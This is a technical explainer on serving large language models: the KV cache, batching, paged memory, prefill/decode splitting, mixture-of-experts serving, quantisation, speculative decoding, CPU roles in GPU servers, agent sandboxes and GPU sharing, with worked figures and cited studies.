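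In decode, the chip must read the same 70 GB for every token. That again takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.1 millisecond. The model therefore cannot write more than 48 tokens per second for this user, however fast the chip calculates, and the answer takes over ten seconds. That is more than 70 times as long as the prompt took to process, even though the prompt was four times as long as the answer.

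Operators track the two phases separately. Time to first token depends mostly on prefill and any queue before it, and time per output token depends on decode.

### The KV cache

Attention lets a model use information from all the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For every token, each layer computes a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes to them. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the server keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the entire text again for every token it writes.

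Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which compare tokens independently. The cache size per token is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, the KV heads are the sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits per number this gives 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 2,000 tokens takes up 0.66 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, takes up 42 GB.

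Older models needed more memory per token to store keys and values. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates 0.8 MB per token for a version of Meta's OPT with only 13 billion parameters. Every attention head in OPT has its own keys and values, while in Llama 3.1 70B eight heads share each set.

DeepSeek has shrunk the cache much further. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list, which takes up 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. The company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 890 bytes per token for a model with 552 billion parameters. That model merges neighbouring tokens into shared entries, reuses the entries across layers and stores most of them at 4 bits. A million tokens would take up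 0.89 GB, compared with 328 GB in Llama 3.1 70B, if Llama could handle a text that long. The 890 bytes exclude a separate cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the text.

### Batching

As with the smaller Llama 3 8B, the H100's arithmetic units sit idle for more than 99 percent of decode. Servers therefore run many users' requests in one batch. At 8 bits, the batch could grow to almost 300 users before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights from memory.

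In practice the memory fills up first. The parameters take up 70 of the H100's 80 GB, and 10 GB of cache is enough for only 15 conversations of 2,000 tokens. The chip also has to read each conversation's cache at every step, and users cannot share that reading as they share the parameters. With M for the bytes of parameters, b for the number of users, L for the length of each conversation, k for the cache per token and W for the memory bandwidth:

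time per step = (M + b × L × k) ÷ W

With 15 users, generating one token for each takes 80 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or 24 milliseconds. The server generates about 630 tokens per second in total instead of 48, and each user still gets 42.

Two H100s can split one copy of the parameters and have 90 GB left for the cache. They can therefore serve about 137 users, nine times as many as one H100, at the same speed per user. This estimate ignores working memory and the time the chips spend exchanging results. The gain in capacity is why operators often spread a model over more GPUs than it needs.

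The server also has to decide when requests enter and leave the batch. Kwon and colleagues describe the problem with the simplest method, which runs each batch until its longest answer is complete before starting the next. Short requests are held up by longer ones in the same batch, and new requests have to wait until the whole batch finishes. Continuous batching, also called iteration-level scheduling, removes finished requests and adds new ones after every step, so a new request waits for one step instead of an entire batch.

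When the cache is full, new requests queue even if the chip has spare computing capacity. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) gives an extreme example from a modified version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that passes the text through some of its layers eight times. On four NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, storing a separate cache for each pass filled the memory, and users waited minutes for a first token. Storing only the cache from the last pass cut the median wait by a factor of up to 29.7.

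### Paged memory

A server does not know in advance how long an answer will be, so early serving software reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible answer. Most answers ended well before that. Kwon and colleagues found that between 20 and 38 percent of the cache memory in such systems actually held tokens.

PagedAttention manages the cache with a method that operating systems have long used for ordinary memory. It divides the cache into small blocks of equal size, puts them wherever there is space, and keeps a table of where each conversation's blocks are. A conversation gets a new block only when it has filled the last one. Requests that begin with the same text can share the blocks for it. vLLM, the serving program built around this method, handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same delay and has become one of the standard programs for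 running open models.

The scattered blocks slow down the attention calculation. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that the paged version of one widely used attention program was up to 37 percent slower in prefill and up to 12 percent slower in decode. It proposes dropping PagedAttention and letting the GPU's own virtual memory handle allocation. For most services, the loss in speed was still much smaller than the gain from fitting more users into memory. PagedAttention suits newer models less well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the two models that preceded V4.1-Flash, explains that their layers keep caches of different sizes and discard entries by different rules. This breaks the assumptions behind PagedAttention, so DeepSeek wrote its own memory layout.

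### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share a GPU. If a 2,000-token prompt joins the batch in the example, its 0.14 seconds of arithmetic delay every other user by about the time it takes to generate six tokens. A 128,000-token prompt would delay them by at least nine seconds.

One remedy, used by a system called Sarathi-Serve, is to cut the prompt into chunks and process a chunk alongside each decode step. The other is to use separate GPUs for prefill and decode. A prefill machine reads the prompt, then sends the KV cache over the network to a decode machine, which writes the answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, a link of 50 GB per second carries the cache of a 2,000-token prompt in 13 milliseconds and that of a 128,000-token prompt in 0.84 seconds.

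According to the survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), Splitwise measured how differently the two phases use several generations of GPUs and proposed different hardware for each phase. *DistServe* (2024) reports up to 7.4 times lower cost per query, counting only requests that meet set limits on delay. The serving platform of Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, also splits the phases. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform handled 75 percent more requests under real workloads, which is a better guide to what an operator can expect than the throughput gain of up to 525 percent in some simulations.

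Splitting prefill and decode across machines has two drawbacks, according to *Duplex* (2024). The mix of long prompts and long answers changes over the day, so one group of machines is often underused. Each group also needs its own copy of the parameters. Two H100s that share one copy of Llama 3.1 70B can serve 137 users, but if one does prefill and the other decode, the decode GPU has room for only 15. *Duplex* finds that these drawbacks lower total throughput. This result and DistServe's can both be right, because DistServe counts only requests served within a time limit and *Duplex* counts everything served. *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* (2026) cites later work that found the better choice depends on the operator's time limits for the first token and for each later token. Large fleets have the most to gain from splitting, because they can shift machines between the phases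 and the extra copies make little difference.

Servers can also keep a conversation's cache after answering, so that the next message does not require prefill from the beginning. Mooncake stores these caches in the GPU cluster's CPU memory and solid-state drives. According to *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026), earlier split systems stored everything until space ran out, then usually dropped whatever had gone unused the longest. DeepSeek found in production that its models' cache of recent tokens is useless within minutes, while the main cache is reused for days. For V4.1-Flash, it therefore keeps the recent part briefly in ordinary memory and the main part on drives for at least 72 hours. The model is also designed around the split between phases, using 8 billion parameters per token in prefill, where arithmetic is scarce, and 16 billion in decode.

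### Mixture-of-experts models across many GPUs

Serving users together saves much less parameter reading in a mixture-of-experts model than in a model without experts, because the users' tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and picks eight of them for each token. With one user, the server reads 37 billion parameters per step. With 32 users who choose experts at random, it reads about 64 percent of the experts, or some 430 billion parameters, and each expert gets only one token on average. The reading per token therefore falls to a little over a third of what it is with one user, compared with a thirty-second in a model without experts.

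Giving each expert 300 tokens would take a batch of 9,600 tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that mixture-of-experts models need significantly more simultaneous users to reach the same economy of scale. They are cheap to run for one person or for many thousands, but comparatively expensive for a few dozen.

Operators of large services use expert parallelism across dozens of GPUs, as in training, so that each expert receives tokens from all of them. Network speed then limits how fast the model can answer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* considers a case with one expert per GPU and 32 tokens at a time. Sending the tokens out and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds over links of 50 GB per second. Two batches alternate, one computing while the other communicates, so each layer takes 242 microseconds. All 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which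 limits each user to at most 67 tokens per second. In a rack such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, whose links carry 900 GB per second, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. DeepSeek calls that number purely theoretical, but it explains why NVIDIA sells whole racks as single computers.

Other companies can copy the method. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's model with open-source software on 96 rented H100s, with input processing and output generation on separate GPUs and the model's experts spread across many GPUs. Each eight-GPU server processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second.

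### Smaller numbers and guessed tokens

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, so during decode the chip has less to read and more memory free for users' conversations. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 35 GB, which leaves 45 GB for cache on one H100. That is enough for 68 conversations of 2,000 tokens instead of 15, or for one conversation of 128,000 tokens.

Developers used to release models at 16 bits and leave compression to others. DeepSeek instead trained its V4 models to work with 4-bit experts during post-training. On current chips this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic, because the chips multiply the experts' 4-bit parameters by 8-bit inputs no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. V4.1-Flash extends 4-bit storage to the main KV cache. The cache of recent tokens stays at 8 bits because it is more sensitive to rounding.

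Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast module guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with the correct token. The chip reads the parameters only once for the whole check, so checking several tokens takes little more time than generating one. If the module guesses one token per pass and is right with probability a, each pass yields 1 + a tokens on average. DeepSeek-V3's module guesses one extra token and is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so the formula gives 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass. DeepSeek measured a speedup close to that, at 1.8 times.

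The gain shrinks on a busy server, because checking a wrong guess takes time that the arithmetic units could spend on other users' tokens. The module in V4.1-Flash guesses five tokens and estimates how likely each is to be right. The server then adjusts how many it checks according to its load.

### DeepSeek's fleet in 2025

Companies rarely publish how they serve their models, but DeepSeek did so for the 24 hours up to noon on 28 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints the account. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 GPUs. The peak was 278 servers, or 2,224 GPUs, slightly more than the 2,048 DeepSeek had used to train V3. At night it moved some of the servers to research and training.

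Users sent 608 billion tokens that day and received 168 billion. DeepSeek already had the cache for 56.3 percent of the input on disk, so it did not have to compute that part. A server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including those from the cache, or wrote about 14,800 in decode. Dividing the day's totals by these rates gives about 96 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the reported average.

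Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that speed, 168 billion tokens a day correspond to about 93,000 answers in progress at any moment, or roughly 700 per decode server and 88 per decode GPU. The average conversation had 4,989 tokens in its cache, which take up 0.35 GB at 70 KB per token, so 88 conversations use 31 GB of an H800's 80 GB of memory. They would need 227 GB with a cache like Llama 3.1 405B's. By this estimate, much of the fleet's capacity comes from DeepSeek's compression of the cache.

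DeepSeek estimated the cost of serving its models at $87,072 a day, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and the revenue at $562,027, a profit of 545 percent on cost. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* cites this as confirmation that the approach is commercially feasible. But the revenue is hypothetical, because DeepSeek priced every token at R1's rate, including those from the website and app. The cost includes only the rent of the GPUs that served the models.

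### A benchmark across chips

Operators can serve more users at once by giving each one slower output, so a single figure for tokens per second is of little use for comparing chips. InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on chips from NVIDIA and AMD, compares the chips at equal speed per user. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe the benchmark as open source in *InferenceX v2*, so others can check the results.

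SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives results up to 22 July 2026 for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The largest model it covers is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. At 100 tokens per second for each user, NVIDIA's B300 generated 193 tokens per second per GPU, the B200 generated 117 and AMD's MI355X generated 57. That is enough for about two users per B300, one per B200 and one for every two MI355X chips. MiniMax M3, with 428 billion parameters, reached 685 tokens per second per GPU on the B200, enough for almost seven users.

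These numbers are far below the 88 users per decode GPU in DeepSeek's fleet, which used much older chips. The main reason is that DeepSeek gave each user about a fifth as many tokens per second. V4-Pro is also a larger model, and the benchmark's prompts are longer. For a single chip and model, when each user gets 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per GPU, apparently counting prompts as well as answers. The highest throughput in any setup was three times that.

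SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that serving R1 at 54 tokens per second per user costs $0.59 per million tokens on the older H100 and $0.082 on a GB200 NVL72 rack, about a seventh as much. SemiAnalysis also estimates that an hour of a GB200 chip costs 1.6 times as much as an hour of an H100, so each chip in the rack would be producing about eleven times as many tokens as an H100. Its peak 8-bit speed is only two or three times as high. Fast links and 4-bit arithmetic could explain much of the difference, but some of it may come from the accounting. When prefill and decode run on separate groups of chips, SemiAnalysis divides the cost by one group instead of all the chips, and it warns against comparing the result directly with setups that don't separate the two.

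Software updates also change how chips rank from month to month. AMD's chips ran DeepSeek V4 very badly when it was released, but SemiAnalysis measured a more than hundredfold improvement by day 26. A benchmark from a model's first weeks therefore mostly measures how far programmers have got in optimizing the software for each chip.

MLPerf, an older benchmark, uses results that vendors submit themselves. The Decoder reports that in the April 2026 round, NVIDIA connected 288 GPUs across four racks and processed about 2.49 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1. That is about 8,700 tokens per second per GPU, but the test set no limit on how long a user waits.

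### The smallest workable hardware

The parameters have to fit in memory with some room for the cache. At 4 bits per parameter, which is about as small as a model gets without a marked loss of quality, a model takes half as many bytes as it has parameters. The table applies this to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The figures for the two Llama models are upper limits calculated with conversations of 2,000 tokens, and the others come from measurements.

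| Model | Memory for parameters | Hardware | Simultaneous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4 GB (4 bits) | laptop with 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 1, at 12 tokens/s |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB (16 bits) | one H100 | about 240 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 GB (8 bits) | one H100 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35 GB (4 bits) | one H100 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | at least 142 GB (mostly 4 bits) | one older AMD server with 512 GB | 64, at 21 tokens/s |
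| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | at least 800 GB (mostly 4 bits) | one server with eight B300s | about 15, at 100 tokens/s |

Small models run on almost any hardware, and medium ones need a single data-centre GPU or a few cheaper cards. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that four of Intel's Arc Pro B70 workstation cards, with a total of 128 GB of memory, can run models of 120 billion parameters.

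V4-Flash can run on older hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) served it on four MI250 accelerators, a generation that AMD launched in 2021. With one user, the server generated 89 tokens per second. Total output reached 1,042 tokens per second with 32 users and 1,327 with 64, so doubling the users raised output by only about 27%. These rates measure steady generation and exclude the time new requests take to enter the batch.

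A frontier-size model needs a full server of recent chips. V4-Pro does not fit on eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total, but fits on eight H200s, the version of the H100 with 141 GB per chip. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits, so it needs something like the DGX B300. A rack can serve far more people. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists between 381 and 1,106 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, depending on the speed per user, and between 5 and 32 on the MI355X. If those figures cover a full rack of 72 GPUs and a server of eight, the rack handles about four to twelve times as many requests per GPU.

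The minimum is lower still for someone who needs only one answer at a time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* mentions that a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer GPU, can run the complete 671-billion-parameter model at nearly 20 tokens per second. DeepSeek's own service gave its users about the same speed, but with an average of 51 users per GPU.

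## What the CPUs do

The CPUs in a GPU server, known as the host, open files, accept messages from users and set the order of requests, none of which a GPU can do. They send the GPUs instructions for their calculations. They also run the programs that AI agents use, which has made server CPUs scarce in 2026.

### The host's jobs

During training, the host reads text from storage, arranges it in batches and copies each batch to the GPUs before they need it. If the model also trains on pictures, the host decodes and resizes them first. The host writes the checkpoints and sets up the network connections between GPUs, although in many clusters the gradients travel from GPU to GPU without passing through a CPU.

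When a user's request reaches the server, the host splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. A scheduling program decides which requests join the next batch. The host then launches kernels, the small GPU programs that each do one step, such as a matrix multiplication. Software can record a long series of kernels and launch them all with one command, a feature NVIDIA calls CUDA Graphs. The host still has to act at least once per token to pick the token, check whether the answer has ended and start the next pass.

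### When the host is too slow

In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when these jobs compete for too few CPU cores. They ran three models on four or eight H100s, with the number of cores ranging from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU. A stream of requests, some as long as 114,000 tokens, kept the server busy while they timed a separate request of 2,800 tokens.

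With plenty of cores, the first token of that request arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner than with the fewest. Some servers with few cores did not respond within the 200-second limit. In one test with four GPUs and five cores, the CPU ran at nearly full load for up to 100 seconds while the GPUs were idle.

The GPUs' calculations took the same time, within one percent, whether the server had 6 or 32 CPU cores. The delay came from the steps where GPUs combine their partial results, which took 3.47 times as long on average with 6 cores as with 32. If the CPU launches a kernel one millisecond late on one GPU, the other seven wait a millisecond for it. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool counts a waiting GPU as busy, so an operator can easily miss the problem.

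More cores do not remove all of the delay. Under load, the time the host needed for each step rose from 2–16 milliseconds to 46–73 milliseconds, and it stayed high even on servers with many cores. One H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to write a token for each of 15 users of Llama 3.1 70B, so a host under load can take longer than the GPU. The delay affects mixture-of-experts models sooner, because the GPU finishes each step faster and the host has less time to prepare the next one.

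Long conversations make the host's share larger. The server keeps the KV cache from earlier turns, so the GPU processes only the new text, but common serving programs split the entire conversation into tokens again at every turn. When Chung and colleagues added 256 new tokens to long stored conversations, tokenising took up to about 80 percent of the time to the first token. Much of that delay is a software problem. A faster tokeniser let one overloaded server finish a test it had previously failed, although its first token still took 2.13 times as long as with plenty of cores.

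These tests put the host under severe strain that a customer renting a whole server will rarely see. Core shortages are more common on shared machines. In the 2024 records of a university teaching cluster, Chung and colleagues found jobs that had reserved four or eight H100s but only one CPU core. Each task got one core by default, and some students probably did not know they had to ask for more.

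### vCPUs and rented GPU machines

A vCPU is usually one thread, or stream of instructions, and many CPU cores can run two threads at once. AWS's *CPU options for Amazon EC2 instances* gives the example of a machine with two cores, two threads per core and therefore four vCPUs. Two threads on the same core share its arithmetic circuits, so two vCPUs are usually slower than two full cores.

The definition of a vCPU varies between machines. On AWS machines with Amazon's Graviton CPUs, a vCPU is a whole core, according to the AWS text quoted in *What is a vCPU on a C7a instance*. Google Cloud normally counts each thread as a vCPU, but it counts each physical core on its A5X machine, which has two NVIDIA Vera CPUs. The A5X therefore has 176 vCPUs, and would have 352 if Google counted threads.

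The table shows three of Google's machines. Cores per GPU are calculated from the vCPU counts, at two threads per core for the first two machines.

| Machine | GPUs | vCPUs | Cores per GPU | CPU memory (GB) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 High | 8 H100 | 208 | 13 | 1,872 | 640 |
| A4 | 8 B200 | 224 | 14 | 3,968 | 1,440 |
| A5X | 4 Rubin | 176 | 44 | 1,440 | 1,152 |

Chung and colleagues consider fewer than four to eight CPU cores per GPU risky, and all three machines have more than eight. Google's older A2 machines have 12 vCPUs, or about six cores, for each A100, which is within the four-to-eight range.

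Adding CPU cores costs little. At the same study's prices, 16 more vCPUs at $0.05 an hour each would add $0.80 to the $55.04 an hour that AWS charges for eight H100s, or about 1.5 percent. Having too few cores can leave the GPUs idle, which can easily cost an operator far more than the extra cores would.

### CPU memory as overflow space

The A3 High has nearly three times as much CPU memory as GPU memory, so CPU memory is a natural place for parameters or KV caches that don't fit in HBM. But in most servers, data moves between the CPU and GPU over PCIe, a general-purpose link that is much slower than HBM. Its fifth generation carries up to 64 GB per second, about 2 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculates that reading a 50 GB cache takes 15 milliseconds from HBM and 800 from CPU memory.

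Suppose a user asks a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document, and the server has already processed the document with Llama 3.1 405B. The stored cache takes up about 33 GB. At PCIe's peak speed, fetching it takes roughly 500 milliseconds, while processing the question takes about 13 at the H100's 8-bit peak. (One H100 could not hold this model, but splitting it over several GPUs speeds up both parts.) More generally, fetching takes longer than computing when

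K ÷ T > (F × B) ÷ (k × C)

where K is the number of stored tokens, T the number of new ones, F the operations per new token, B the bandwidth of the link, k the cache size per token and C the GPU's speed. For this model and chip the limit is about 50 stored tokens per new one. Half the turns in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations exceed 100. In the study's measurements, transfers took up to 99 percent of the response time, and the GPUs drew on average 28 percent of their rated power.

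Fetching the stored cache is faster than recomputing it, even though it looks like a poor use of a GPU. At the 15 GB per second that the study measured over PCIe, fetching the cache takes just over two seconds. Without it, the GPU would have to process all 65,000 tokens again, which takes about 26 seconds even at peak speed.

NVIDIA's Grace and Vera CPUs connect to the GPU through a faster link, NVLink-C2C. The CPU and GPU share coherent memory, which means that each can read the other's memory directly and the hardware keeps the data consistent between them. ServeTheHome lists 900 GB per second for Grace's link and 1.8 TB per second for Vera's. Those figures combine both directions, so the GPU can read from CPU memory at half that speed. Vera's own memory holds up to 1.5 TB and delivers 1.2 TB per second, compared with 480 GB and 512 GB per second for Grace.

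Lin, Guo and Lin (2026), in *DAK*, give the example of a 140 GB model on a Grace Hopper chip, which pairs a Grace CPU with a GPU that has 96 GB of HBM. With 32 users, about 40 percent of the parameters and cache has to stay in CPU memory, or some 60 GB. If the GPU reads all of it for every token, the best possible time per step is:

- 42 milliseconds if everything could fit in HBM at 3.6 TB per second, the speed implied by Lin's figures
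- 133 milliseconds with NVLink-C2C at 450 GB per second
- 940 milliseconds with PCIe at 64 GB per second

So the faster link reduces the slowdown from about 22 times to about three. Software determines how close a server gets to that limit. Most programs copy the parameters into HBM shortly before the GPU needs them, but the copies take up space in HBM and copying competes with the GPU's other reads. Lin and colleagues had the GPU's processors read CPU memory directly, and report up to three times the throughput of earlier programs on Grace Hopper and 1.8 times on a PCIe system.

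Newer GPUs don't necessarily reduce the penalty for reading CPU memory. Vera's link is twice as fast as Grace's, but Rubin's HBM delivers 19.2 TB per second. A Rubin GPU therefore reads its own memory at least 21 times as fast as it reads the CPU's, up from eight times on Grace Hopper.

### Agents and their sandboxes

An agent is a language model that works in steps. It writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. The command might run a program, search a set of documents or open a web page in a browser. These commands run on CPUs, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's mistakes from affecting the rest of the system.

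Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation-class GPU. The other had a 72-core Grace CPU and an H200. The table shows the share of total time that four of the agents spent on their main CPU tool.

| Task | CPU work | RTX Pro 6000 | H200 |
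|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | searching 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Web research | summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming | running shell commands and Python | 25–38% | up to 65% |

The fifth agent solved maths problems with an online calculator and spent most of its time running the language model. In the programming task, the better GPU reduced the time spent running the model, so the CPU's share of the total time rose.

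Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs. The highest figures come from tasks that strongly favour a high CPU share. The document search compared the question with every entry, where many real systems use an approximate search that needs much less computation, and the web agent summarised pages with a CPU program instead of a language model. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger one would usually spend longer on each token, which would lower the CPU's share. The programming result is probably the best guide to the coding agents that people use today, though its range is wide.

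While one agent waits for its program to finish, the GPU can write tokens for others, so a high CPU share also does not mean that the GPU is idle for that long. But commands slow down when too many agents need the CPU at once. When Raj and colleagues ran 128 programming tasks at once instead of 64, the average command took 1.53 times as long on the Intel CPU and 1.94 times as long on Grace. For the web agent, they found that admitting at most 64 requests at a time, instead of the 256 that would suit the GPU, raised throughput by up to 1.7 times.

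Reinforcement learning needs sandboxes in even larger numbers. When a model trains on programming tasks, each attempt needs its own copy of the files and a run of the tests that score it. NVIDIA describes thousands to millions of environments running in parallel, often with one CPU core each. For this purpose it now sells a rack with 256 Vera CPUs, which have 22,528 cores in total, and no GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs but only 3,168 CPU cores. NVIDIA says it has delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI.

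### The shortage of server CPUs

Server CPUs used to arrive within a week or two of an order. By February 2026, Intel was warning some Chinese customers of waits of up to six months and AMD of eight to ten weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026). In May, Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reported similar delays across the wider market, with prices up as much as 20 percent since March. In July, Hsiao's *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (2026) reported that Chinese cloud and internet companies were being pushed into long-term supply commitments.

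Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in April that data centres had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading towards one for one. The starting point is doubtful, because Meta's Llama cluster already had one CPU for every four GPUs in 2024, and a standard server with two CPUs and eight GPUs has the same ratio. Tan also has an interest in predicting demand for CPUs, since Intel sells them. But the waiting times and higher prices show that demand exceeds supply, and the sandbox racks suggest that some of it comes from agents. Agents are unlikely to be the only cause, because AI companies also need CPUs for storage, websites and data processing. Intel described the demand as "traditional compute" driven by the adoption of AI.

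### Running models on CPUs alone

A CPU can also run the language model itself. Memory bandwidth limits the speed for a single user, as it does on a GPU, and an ordinary server CPU has much less bandwidth than a GPU. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) measured 26.4 tokens per second on Amazon's Graviton4 for a model with 11 billion parameters at 8 bits each, which is faster than most people read. Compressing the parameters to about 2.7 bits each raised the speed to 36.8 tokens per second. The chip then read less than half as many bytes per second, probably because it spent time unpacking the compressed parameters. The compressed model also ran on a Pixel 8a phone, at 3.8 tokens per second.

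Large mixture-of-experts models suit CPUs well, because they need a lot of memory but read only part of it for each token. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) describes a server with two AMD CPUs, 1.5 TB of memory and a bandwidth of about 400 GB per second. DeepSeek-V3 would fit easily at 8 bits per parameter. It reads 37 GB per token, so the server could generate at most 11 tokens per second, and a Vera CPU at most 32. Llama 3.1 70B is a tenth of the size but would run at half the speed, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

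Prompts take longer to process because the work depends on arithmetic. Recent Intel server CPUs have circuits for matrix multiplication, called AMX, that work much like a GPU's tensor cores. *DualPace* (2026) cites measurements of 20 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits on Sapphire Rapids CPUs and 40 on the newer Granite Rapids. In its own tests, a 12-core CPU with AMX was still roughly ten times slower than an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, at the main matrix multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model.

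At 40 teraFLOP/s, a single CPU would need about 30,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Matching Meta's 16,384 H100s would take about 164,000 of these CPUs, even if they lost no time to communication. At $0.05 per vCPU per hour, a 64-core CPU with 128 threads rents for $6.40 an hour, close to the $6.88 that AWS charges per H100. If a chip of that size reaches 40 teraFLOP/s, training on CPUs costs at least nine times as much as training on H100s. A thousand such CPUs could train a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in about seven months if they lost no time to communication.

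### Do CPUs belong in the count?

Totals in H100-equivalents count accelerators and leave out ordinary CPUs, and export controls on AI chips are also aimed at accelerators. Leaving CPUs out makes almost no difference when estimating who can train a large model. By measured 16-bit speed, a Granite Rapids CPU is worth only about a twentieth of an H100, so two of them in a server with eight H100s add little more than one percent to the total. Their share is larger by peak 8-bit speed. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives Granite Rapids a peak of 784 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.4 of an H100 by the usual conversion, and at that rate the pair would add 10 percent.

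CPU supply matters more for estimating who can use a model. Someone with no accelerators can run a downloaded model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on an ordinary server for a single user, though far too slowly for a service with many users. Intel and AMD sell server CPUs to Chinese customers, who in early 2026 were waiting because supply was short. A company with plenty of GPUs may run fewer agents than one would estimate from its H100-equivalents if it cannot get enough CPUs for the agents' sandboxes.

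## Dividing one GPU among several users

At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 4 GB, a twentieth of an H100's memory. Someone who rents a whole H100 to run it for a few colleagues pays for a chip that is idle most of the day. Providers can share a GPU among customers in several ways, which differ in how well they protect each customer's speed and data from the other customers.

### Why operators share GPUs

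Alibaba Cloud runs a marketplace, Model Studio, where customers can call thousands of models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 779 of them. The least-used 94 percent received 1.35 percent of the requests but occupied 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs. Those GPUs, more than 5,000 in all, each received fewer than 0.2 requests per second on average. A GPU that serves one popular model can typically handle several requests per second.

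In *C2CServe*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three weeks of records from another Alibaba service and found that the median model was idle for 96 percent of the hours observed. They treat the records as typical of language models, although the paper they cite for the data is about diffusion models, which mostly generate images. They also found that one model was often busy while another was idle, so total demand was steadier than demand for any single model. Sharing a GPU among several models can therefore keep it busier than giving each model its own.

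### Whole GPUs, turns and MPS

Cloud customers often rent a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called a hypervisor keeps the VMs apart. With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one VM direct control of a whole GPU. No other customer can use that GPU's processors or memory, and programs run at nearly full speed. The VM may still compete for the server's network and storage with VMs that hold its other GPUs. The provider must clear the GPU's memory before the next customer gets it, or that customer might find leftover data.

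Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on the same GPU, each using all the processors for a few milliseconds, so each additional active user slows everyone down. The programs' data stays in memory between turns, so all the users' models have to fit there at once. A program cannot simply read another's data, because each has its own memory addresses. But basic time-slicing doesn't limit how much memory a program takes, so one user can fill the GPU's memory and make the others' programs fail.

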